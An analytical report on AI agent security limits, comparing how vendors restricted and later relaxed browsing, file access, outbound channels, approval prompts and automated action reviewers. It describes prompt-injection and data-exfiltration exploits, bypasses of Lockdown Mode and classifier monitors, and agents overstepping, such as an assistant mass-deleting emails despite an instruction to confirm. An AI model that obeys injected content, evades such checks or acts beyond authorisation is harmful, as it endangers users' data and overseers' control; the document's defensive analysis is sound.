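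In Claude Cowork, users chose which folders and connectors Claude could see, and choosing a folder took a few clicks. Claude was supposed to ask before taking significant actions. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes how code ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. Anthropic warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and that it might misunderstand instructions. Within days, security researchers found a way to smuggle files out (Willison, 2026). Anthropic still extended Cowork to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January, to companies on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February.

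ChatGPT Work followed on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says the agent can work for hours, using material in the customer's apps and files to produce finished spreadsheets, slides, documents and web apps. On a desktop computer, it can use local files and operate other programs by clicking and typing. It can also run on a schedule while the user is away, for instance updating a document from new Slack messages.

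*Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) examined the cloud version from the outside. Each customer's agent gets a substantial computer, with eight processors on the Pro plan, where it can install software, write scripts and keep databases. The agent receives a profile of the user from ChatGPT's memory but cannot change it. Willison (2026) called the product "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful".

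OpenAI at first severely restricted ChatGPT's cloud browser. According to an early version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages. It did not sign in to websites, use password managers or make payments, and a task that needed any of these stopped, so the browser could find a flight but not book it.

Even so, the lethal trifecta remained possible. One suggested task was to take details from a connected email account and use them to track a package on a public tracking page. To do this, the agent has to read private mail, open a page that outsiders control and type into a form.

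The table compares the limits at launch. A dash means that the vendor did not mention the point.

| | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Claude for Chrome | Atlas's agent | Cowork | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jul 2026 |
| Main use | Web errands | Research and web errands | Office chores in the browser | Errands while browsing | Work on local files | Finished work from apps and files |
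| Memory | — | Off | — | Off | — | Can read, not edit |
| User's files | — | Through connectors | — | Blocked | Chosen folders | On desktop, with permission |
| Running code | — | Yes, with limited network | — | Blocked in the browser | Yes, isolated | Yes |
| Downloads | — | Yes | — | Blocked | — | Yes |
| Passwords | User types them | User types them | — | Saved ones blocked | — | No sign-in in cloud browser |
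| Financial sites | Supervised, banking declined | Supervised, transfers refused | Blocked | Supervised | — | No payments in cloud browser |
| Main cost of the limits | Interruptions | Having to watch, no memory | No banking | No work on files | Choosing folders | Cloud tasks stop at sign-in |

All five agents sold for web tasks could read pages by untrusted authors, although limiting them to pages by trusted authors would have blocked most injected instructions. The vendors instead restricted the agents' use of passwords, memory and money.

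Danger clearly influenced these restrictions too. OpenAI let its agents buy groceries but not transfer money from a bank, probably because the possible loss was larger. It relied on training the model to refuse such requests, but in tests ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial requests, compared with 98% for Operator on o3.

### Limits that vendors later changed

The ban on signing in did not last. About three weeks after ChatGPT Work's launch, Shlok signed in to Google during one task and found that a new task was still signed in. According to a later version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, users enter passwords in a secure form that the model can't see and stay signed in until the session expires. The suggested tasks now include comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software. The agent asks before making a payment. It also asks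 before opening a new website, and MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* confirms that this is the default.

Operator had let users log in to websites eighteen months earlier, so OpenAI already knew how to keep passwords away from the model. The ban may have existed only because the feature was unfinished, and some of the limits in the table may not have been decisions about risk.

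Anthropic relaxed its block on financial sites. According to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent now asks for permission before opening them, while adult and pirated material is still blocked. In the extension's newer side panel, software approves or blocks each action by default, without asking the user every time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* release notes show that defaults for companies also loosened. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI let ChatGPT draft emails and create documents in Microsoft and Google apps, but kept these actions off until an administrator enabled them. It released new Google Drive actions on 25 March switched on by default, and did the same on 22 April with workspace agents, which automate a team's tasks across its connected apps. By contrast, ChatGPT agent had been off by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. One exception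 to the trend was a feature few office workers would miss, a developer mode that lets OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inspect a browser's network traffic. It was off by default when it arrived in June.

Two of Anthropic's limits became stricter. During the 2025 pilot, Claude could make a purchase once the user confirmed it. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* now lists making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails as prohibited in every mode, although the company's safety page still says users are responsible for any purchases Claude makes. *Use Claude Cowork safely* says users will get a permission prompt before any permanent deletion, even in the mode that skips all other approvals.

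Making an agent ask before it deletes files barely reduces its usefulness, because people seldom want files deleted without being asked. Purchases are a better test of whether commercial value decides which capabilities get restricted. Buying something with an agent is about as risky with Claude as with ChatGPT, but OpenAI, which had used grocery shopping to advertise three of its agents, allowed purchases, while Anthropic, which had advertised office chores, stopped allowing them. The thesis would predict this difference, although Anthropic may just have been more cautious.

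### Better defences or a different product

The largest change came when OpenAI replaced Atlas. Atlas's agent could not access local files or other apps, but ChatGPT Work, on sale less than nine months later, could access both with the user's permission. OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists downloads and support for account logins among the successor's improvements.

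Part of this change is smaller than it looks, because ChatGPT agent was already running code and downloading files three months before Atlas's agent was forbidden to. In January 2026, while the Atlas ban was still in force, Willison found that ordinary ChatGPT could install software packages and download files in an isolated container (Willison 2026, *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*). OpenAI was evidently comfortable with code running on a separate machine, but not in the user's own browser, next to signed-in accounts. Isolation can therefore explain the code that ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud, but not the desktop version, which handles the user's own files and, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, can work in the user's regular Chrome browser on sites where they are already signed in.

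There are two plausible explanations for the desktop version. OpenAI's defences may have improved enough to make local access acceptable, or it may have started selling a product that was worthless without local access. In the cost model, a vendor keeps a limit as long as the limit costs less than the vendor's share of the loss it prevents. Better defences reduce that loss, while selling a product that depends on local access raises the cost of the limit.

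A vendor may drop a restriction because defences have improved or because the restriction has begun to cost it more business, and the two reasons have very different consequences for everyone else. Suppose that blocking local files costs a browser vendor 1 a year and prevents a loss of 10, of which the vendor would bear 20%. The block saves the vendor 2, which is more than it costs, so the vendor keeps it. If better defences cut the loss to 4, the block saves the vendor only 0.8, so the vendor drops it and a loss of 4 remains. If instead the vendor begins selling an agent that works on files, the block might cost 30, and the vendor would drop it even though the loss is still 10.

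Anthropic's figures support the first explanation, at least for Claude. The company now reports that under 0.08% of attacks on Claude in Chrome succeed, down from 11.2% in the pilot. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio between the figures means little, but even if the later attacks were easier, that alone would be unlikely to explain such a large fall. Opening financial sites to Claude is a reasonable response to better defences, since attacks now seldom succeed.

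OpenAI also released ChatGPT Work with a second model that reviews important actions before they happen, and the cloud browser later began checking for phishing before each sign-in. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes mixed results for the model behind ChatGPT Work. The model resisted injections typed directly into the chat, but attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content, which is how they reach an agent.

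Atlas's history is also evidence against the explanation that OpenAI relaxed its limits because security steadily improved. From October 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI updated the browser almost weekly. It added tab groups and saved prompts, and made the agent more persistent at tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails. None of the updates lifted a limit on what the agent could reach, though Atlas was an obvious place to start if falling risk was the reason. However, OpenAI may have been saving its effort for Atlas's successor, or may have made its main security gains after March.

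The commercial reasons for a new product are easier to document. By July 2026, more than 5 million people used Codex every week, over a million of them for work other than software development. Their use showed that they wanted an agent with access to files and code. OpenAI built ChatGPT Work on Codex, where both were essential. In SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller said OpenAI was also behind its rivals in selling to companies and under pressure to catch up.

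On this evidence, redefinition explains agents' access to local files and apps better than improved defences do. OpenAI introduced that access together with a product that depended on it, and did not argue at launch that an agent with the access was as safe as Atlas's agent had been without it. For Claude's access to financial sites, improved defences are at least as likely an explanation.

Testers could settle the matter by running the same attacks against Atlas as it was in October 2025 and ChatGPT Work as it was in July 2026, with every filter and confirmation in place, and estimating both the success rate and the damage. They would test ChatGPT Work with and without local access. If it caused less expected damage with local access than Atlas did without it, the defences would be a sufficient explanation. Outsiders would struggle to set this up. According to news.baeke.info's *What Simon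 Willison found inside ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI's documentation was so thin that Willison had to ask the agent for a list of its 223 tools and 44 skills.

OpenAI's internal records would also help, particularly any showing whether its security staff judged local access safe before or after managers put it on the product plan. Its response to a serious failure would be useful evidence too. A vendor that allowed local access because it trusted its defences would probably withdraw that access when someone broke them, at least until it had a fix. If customers buy the product for that access, the vendor is more likely to keep it available while patching the flaw.

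### OpenClaw, where users set the permissions

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people install on their own machine, often an always-on laptop or a rented server. No vendor decides what it may access. According to Shlok, it can create folders, install software, maintain databases and reuse all of them in later conversations. ChatGPT Work's agent has less freedom. It starts each task in a separate folder and needs a dedicated tool to search old conversations.

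Shlok considers OpenClaw's arrangement unsafe for ordinary users and suspects that OpenAI's separation is partly a guardrail. He also gives commercial and practical reasons for this design, which reuses systems that already serve ChatGPT's customers and leaves OpenAI in control of what they see and how they share it. A vendor can therefore profit even from a restriction that prevents no losses.

In February, Willison (2026) quoted an OpenClaw user who had told the assistant to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails at great speed. Messages sent from the user's phone did not stop it, so the user had to run to the computer. One of its commands was meant to trash everything in the inbox older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. No attacker was involved. The instruction to confirm was only text for the model to interpret, whereas Cowork blocks a deletion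 until the user clicks "Allow".

The owner of an OpenClaw assistant bears most of the loss when it destroys their mail, so s, the share of the loss borne by whoever sets the permissions, is close to 1. This owner had still given the assistant access to the whole inbox and permission to delete from it. Since some people choose such broad powers at their own risk, vendors' ability to leave losses with their customers can't be the only reason agents have them. These people may underestimate the risk, and enthusiasts who install an open-source agent are probably bolder than the average ChatGPT customer. A survey of OpenClaw users' settings would be more informative than launch posts, because it would show which capabilities people keep when no company has chosen for them and which they switch off after an accident.

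## Limits on what an agent can send out

Vendors have usually responded to data theft by closing an outbound channel, which is often just a web address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to find cars for sale nearby. ChatGPT knows where the user lives, so it may reply with a link whose address ends in "London", and opening the link sends that location to the car site. This helps the user, but an attacker who gets an agent to open an address on the attacker's own site can read any sensitive information the address contains in the site's log.

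### From blocked images to cached pages

Vendors first restricted image loading, which can leak data through image URLs. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from loading most outside images that May. OpenAI added a check that December, initially leaving out its Mac and iPhone apps, and strengthened it around August 2025.

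A list of permitted sites covers more than images. Before the agent's request goes out, ordinary software checks the destination against the list and refuses anything that isn't on it, so somebody has to keep the list up to date. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, made such a list compulsory for its Agentforce agents from 8 September 2025. Administrators had to add every outside site their agents needed or risk disruption, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

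OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why the company did not rely on a list of permitted sites for ChatGPT. Many reputable sites automatically forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a permitted site and end at an attacker's. People also visit far more sites than any list could include, and they learn from frequent false alarms to click through warnings without reading them.

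Before ChatGPT automatically opens a web address, OpenAI's software checks whether that exact address is in an index of public web pages. The crawler that builds the index has no access to anyone's conversations, so an address it has recorded existed independently of the conversation and is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If the address is in the index, the page opens. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide.

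According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that came from the user or from certain earlier results, such as a web search, and not ones it composed itself. Developers can also list permitted sites or cap the number of pages Claude fetches, though Anthropic sets no cap by default. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against using the tool where Claude handles sensitive data alongside untrusted content.

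Neither rule completely stops an agent from sending information out. Embrace The Red calls OpenAI's check a significant improvement but notes that an agent's choice of which public pages to open can still reveal small amounts of information. Limiting the agent to cached pages is stricter. The agent reads a copy that the vendor saved earlier, so no request reaches the outside site and its owner learns nothing. However, cached pages may be out of date or missing, which is a serious drawback for anyone checking a train time or a share price.

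### Why a fixed rule differs from a model's judgement

A vendor could instead have a second model read incoming text and reject anything malicious. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that such filters usually miss the best attacks, which now resemble the stories a con artist would tell an employee. The filter has to recognise a lie, often without knowing the facts. OpenAI describes a deceptive 2025 email that worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

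OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so the payment system limits how much the worker can refund, whatever the customer says. A limit on what an agent can send out works the same way. An attacker gains nothing by rewording a request, because the wording doesn't affect whether an address is in an index. OpenAI and Willison call such rules deterministic, meaning that the same request always gets the same result.

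A fixed rule ignores context, so it will stop a harmless request to a new address and allow a harmful one to a permitted destination. A model that resists 95% of attacks will sometimes fail to stop an attack it has resisted before, whereas an attack that exploits a gap in a fixed rule will work every time until someone closes the gap. Engineers can at least find the gap, change the rule and check that the same attack no longer works.

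ChatGPT uses both methods. OpenAI reports that most attempts to steal data from conversations fail because the model's training leads it to refuse, and that the address check is meant for attempts that trick the model.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI put its strictest outbound limits into an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting on 13 February for the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The effects below come from the announcement and OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

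| Capability | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Live web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research, including shopping research | Off |
| Images in answers | No images from the web, and others may not appear |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can still upload files |
| Apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode's protections |
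| Apps on company accounts | Administrators choose the apps and actions |
| Memory, uploads and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

OpenAI says the mode is meant for a small number of people, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and is "not necessary for most users". It is designed to stop data from leaving, which is the last step of a theft. Injected instructions can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode will keep data from leaving, and lists enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of capabilities among the remaining risks.

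The table partly fits Willison's view that outbound channels are the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict. Lockdown Mode leaves private data in place, including ChatGPT's memory and the user's uploaded files, and still lets the model read text by strangers. But closing the outbound channels thoroughly meant giving up agent mode, because an agent that fills in forms and places orders has to send data out. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judged that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. Restricting outbound channels therefore takes away less of a product's usefulness if it answers questions than if it runs errands.

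OpenAI introduced a milder measure on the same day, a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. A programmer who gives Codex internet access sees the label beside the setting, along with an explanation of the risks and when the access is appropriate. OpenAI acknowledges that the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address some network-related risks, but argues that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. It plans to remove each label once better security makes the feature safe enough for general use. Until then, OpenAI can keep selling the feature and loses little except the customers the label puts off.

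### The price of an optional safe mode

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode but argued that the need for a special setting means ChatGPT's default settings do not provide robust protection against a determined data thief. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, called the mode an excellent tool for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they hold, and wrote that the loss of functionality is worthwhile for them.

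OpenAI's optional restricted mode is unusually good evidence about why a vendor leaves a risky capability on. OpenAI has already built the restrictions, so the main drawback of making them the default is the value that customers would lose. Its current defaults are consistent with this. Everyone gets the address check, which occasionally shows a warning, while the measures that would remove agent mode and deep research are optional, even though they protect more thoroughly against the same kind of theft.

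OpenAI shows the same preference in the safe mode for company accounts, where it lets administrators keep selected apps available because "some critical workflows rely on apps". The exemption for Codex is weaker evidence, since Codex has its own internet setting with a list of permitted sites, and OpenAI may just have wanted to keep the two controls separate.

The default can still be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that Lockdown Mode costs each user $60 a year in lost usefulness and prevents all data theft. Of 100 users, 99 are students who would each expect to lose $5 a year to theft, and one is an executive working on a merger who would expect to lose $5,000. Switching the mode on for everyone would cost $6,000 and prevent $5,495 in losses, while switching it on only for the executive would cost $60 and prevent $5,000. If users choose correctly, an optional mode is much better than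 a compulsory one, and Stuckey's reply is right.

The case for letting users choose depends on their knowing their own risk, and an executive who never opens the security settings gets no protection. It also depends on users bearing the losses themselves. A student's mailbox contains other people's addresses, medical news and family quarrels. If a theft from it would cost those people an expected $80 a year on top of the student's $5, the mode would be worth its $60, but the student would still leave it off because most of the loss would fall on others. The case for choice is therefore stronger for a person's own notes than for other people's messages in their inbox.

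OpenAI could narrow the gap by offering the restrictions separately, so that someone who never uses agent mode could switch it off and keep live browsing. At present, the main way personal users can adjust the restrictions is to turn all of them off for a single chat. This is convenient when a task needs live information, but the user has to judge which chats are safe.

### Gaps in the rules

In September 2025 Willison noticed that Anthropic's rule let Claude open not only web addresses the user supplied but also links it found on pages it had already fetched. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, later used this exception to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally, and by mid-July 2026 it had fixed it by no longer letting Claude's fetching tool follow links from fetched pages.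 The change is slightly less convenient for users, but Claude can still reach pages through its search tool.

Even a trustworthy site is an unsafe destination if strangers can collect data there. Claude Cowork's default list of permitted sites included an Anthropic service on which an attacker could also have an account. The security company PromptArmor used this gap to get files out within days of the launch.

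Salesforce had left an expired web domain on a list of approved domains for Agentforce. Noma Security found the flaw and showed that attackers could have registered the domain and used it to steal customer records. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.4, and Salesforce fixed it by regaining control of the domain and enforcing its list of trusted addresses. The company made that list compulsory even though it made more work for administrators. Customers buy Agentforce mainly to work with their own sales and service records, so they probably lose less from a limit on outside links than web browser users would.

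Lockdown Mode also had a gap. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found a way around it through ChatGPT's previews of web pages written in code. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November. In *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) points out that the previews were released in February, the same month as Lockdown Mode, but were not on its list of restricted features.

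The repairs show that vendors can usually fix a rule of this kind once someone finds a gap in it. But a vendor has to apply the rule to every feature it adds, and Embrace The Red had warned early in the year that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the address check or use it. A company that adds features every week to meet customer demand keeps creating places where an outbound limit might be missing.

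### Wrong answers and damage inside permitted systems

Even a perfect outbound limit would not stop an attack like Barracuda's invoice email, which relied on a false summary. OpenAI warns that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT answer incorrectly in Lockdown Mode.

Lockdown Mode prevents some damaging actions on personal accounts by turning off agent mode and shopping agents and blocking many changes to connected apps. Companies can keep more of these capabilities. OpenAI's advice to their administrators is about data theft, so it focuses largely on whether an outsider could see the result of an app's action. OpenAI rates posting to a widely visible channel as high risk and changing a record that only trusted colleagues can see as medium risk.

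That ranking makes sense for keeping secrets but is a poor guide to how much harm an action can do. Deleting a year of customer records or changing the bank details on a supplier's account could fall into the medium category, because the attacker would not see the change. A company could use other fixed limits, such as the cap on refunds in OpenAI's comparison. A cap limits the size of each mistake, but the agent can still send a refund within the cap to the wrong person.

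## Approval prompts and the automated checks that replace them

A cap on refunds doesn't stop an agent from refunding the wrong customer, but a person who looks at each refund might notice the mistake. Vendors therefore often make an agent stop and show the user an approval prompt before a risky action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls this "the simplest possible defense" and says that Claude Code launched with it. Claude could read files freely but needed approval to change them, run commands or use the network.

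An approval prompt takes little engineering and leaves every capability in the product. The burden falls mostly on users, who spend time answering prompts, and the vendor notices only if customers become annoyed enough to use the agent less. A prompt may also reduce the vendor's share of any loss, because a user who clicked "Allow" is in a weaker position to blame the product.

### The cost of users' attention

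Security specialists have often ignored the time their advice takes users. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) of Microsoft Research argued that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational, because following it takes everyone effort every day, while only a few would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours recovering. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day takes more time than it could save.

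Herley estimated that an hour of every online American adult's time was worth $2.6 billion in total. Phishing (fake messages and websites that steal passwords) cost about 33 cents per user per year, so spending even a few minutes a year inspecting web addresses would cost more than the fraud. Herley also found no evidence that browser warnings about a site's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms.

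The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose a programmer whose time is worth $90 an hour sees 100 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each. The prompts take nearly 17 minutes a day and cost $25, or 25 cents each, which adds up to $5,500 over 220 working days. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and the programmer always recognises it, the prompts are worth it only if a dangerous command would do more than $2,500 of damage on average. If the programmer recognises only one dangerous command in seven, that threshold rises to $17,500.

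A command that wipes a company's customer database could easily do that much damage, but few mistakes in a hobby project would. A bad command can also harm the programmer's employer and its customers, whereas Herley's users mostly risked their own time because banks refunded the stolen money. A programmer who considers only their own time and risk will therefore read prompts less carefully than others would like.

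If users take one second to approve each prompt without reading it, the same prompts cost only $550 a year but give almost no protection. Neither figure includes the time the agent spends waiting, which can be an hour if it asks for permission just after its user has gone to lunch.

### How programmers deal with the prompts

Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks of launching Claude Code. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Because most commands are harmless, even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

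The steps users took to avoid prompts are better evidence. About half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered anything run with a general-purpose language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. Some 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

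OpenAI found similar habits among Codex users. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that frustrated users switched to full access or allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users often reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that they read a request when they understand it and care about the answer.

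Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its commands as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code later may not reveal that a command deleted data or read a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than the rest. This casts doubt on training as a solution, although these developers may use agents more and so see more prompts.

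Prompts also waste users' attention if they don't explain what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

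Extra prompts can therefore make a product less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that asks for approval five times and another that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second guard's user clicks "Approve" automatically and lets a malicious action through, while the first guard's user is still reading the requests. A vendor that adds a prompt for a minor risk uses up some of the attention its users need for a serious one.

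### How auto mode works

Anthropic first reduced approval prompts with a sandbox, which let Claude work freely inside the project folder but blocked the network by default. Anthropic says this cut prompts by 84%. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company designed it mainly to stop Claude from doing more than the user authorised while trying to help. Past examples inside the company included uploading an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster and trying to restructure a live database.

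The reviewing model, a classifier, receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, so neither Claude nor an attacker can easily influence its decision. If a user asks Claude to tidy up old versions of some code and Claude tries to delete copies on a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Claude then looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Ordinary edits to project files don't go through the classifier.

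Anthropic chose to run its classifier in two stages, which blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Adding the slower second stage cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 7,800 more harmless actions for each extra dangerous one it stopped. But an agent can usually just try again after a needless block, so the first stage alone could still be worthwhile where a mistake would do serious damage.

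### Human reviewers compared with auto mode

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had a research vendor run a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

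The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers stopped, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. Fatigue clearly mattered, but it can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. They may not have understood the commands, or may already have had the habit of clicking "Allow". They also had little reason to care, since none of the code was theirs. Programmers protecting their employer's systems would probably do better, although reaching 89% would take a very large improvement.

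A smaller experiment found no such advantage for automated review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action themselves, and another relied on a model to review them. The group that reviewed actions themselves blocked about six percentage points more of the seven, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size.

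A third group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance and blocked the least, about 20 points less than the people asked to approve each action. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they often agreed, and 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group had a person's approval.

Both results can be true. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, all about things anyone can understand, and more than a third deserved a refusal. A programmer may see hundreds of technical commands, of which perhaps one is bad. People seem to supervise an agent reasonably well when it makes few requests and they are easy to understand, but poorly under the conditions Claude Code had created.

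Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had requested it. Claude had done serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm counted as serious if it was at least about as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

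This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto sessions, manual mode's 6.3% would amount to 0.63 harmful sessions per 1,000 and auto mode's 2.4% to 0.72, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much safer.

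### What uninterrupted work is worth

Auto mode also made Claude Code more useful. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, reports that across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). The pull request figure may exaggerate auto mode's effect, since keen users are more likely both to adopt a new mode and to produce a lot of code.

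Some work depends on the agent not having to wait for approval. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning. Under manual approval, the agent might have stopped at its first unfamiliar command. Zhou usually runs three or four sessions at once, and nobody can carefully read the approval prompts from all of them.

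OpenAI had the same commercial reason to reduce approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to ask permission for a routine web request. With OpenAI's automated reviewer, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often. In an illustration based on the company's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of them, and three ended with a question to the user.

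Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses in Claude Code. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

Customers still approve some actions by hand. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck about switching out of auto mode to check every step himself when Claude works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health lets Claude write code without interruption but does not let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Both check actions that are hard to undo, and Anthropic likewise recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

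### Willison's objections

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything. But the classifier still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and the chance that one gets through grows with every attempt.

Willison worries more about attackers than accidents. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, which include a Trajectory Labs test in which no prompt injection succeeded against auto mode. He imagines a software package with instructions for the agent to download model files before running the tests, where the download command is a malicious program that steals data. Fetching files before a test is ordinary work, and Willison does not see how any version of auto mode could recognise the trick. He would rather find a productive way to run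 agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, outside researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of Anthropic's check on deliberately ambiguous tasks. It missed a far larger share of unauthorised actions than Anthropic had reported from ordinary use. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI say that their testers sometimes misled the company's own automated reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer does not guarantee security.

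### Did safety or unattended work come first?

Auto mode may have served both safety and revenue. Prompts took up users' time, delayed the agent and stopped few dangerous commands, so a check that catches more and interrupts less is better for nearly everyone. In the cost model, auto mode can add more value than it costs to run, in which case a vendor would adopt it even while bearing none of the losses.

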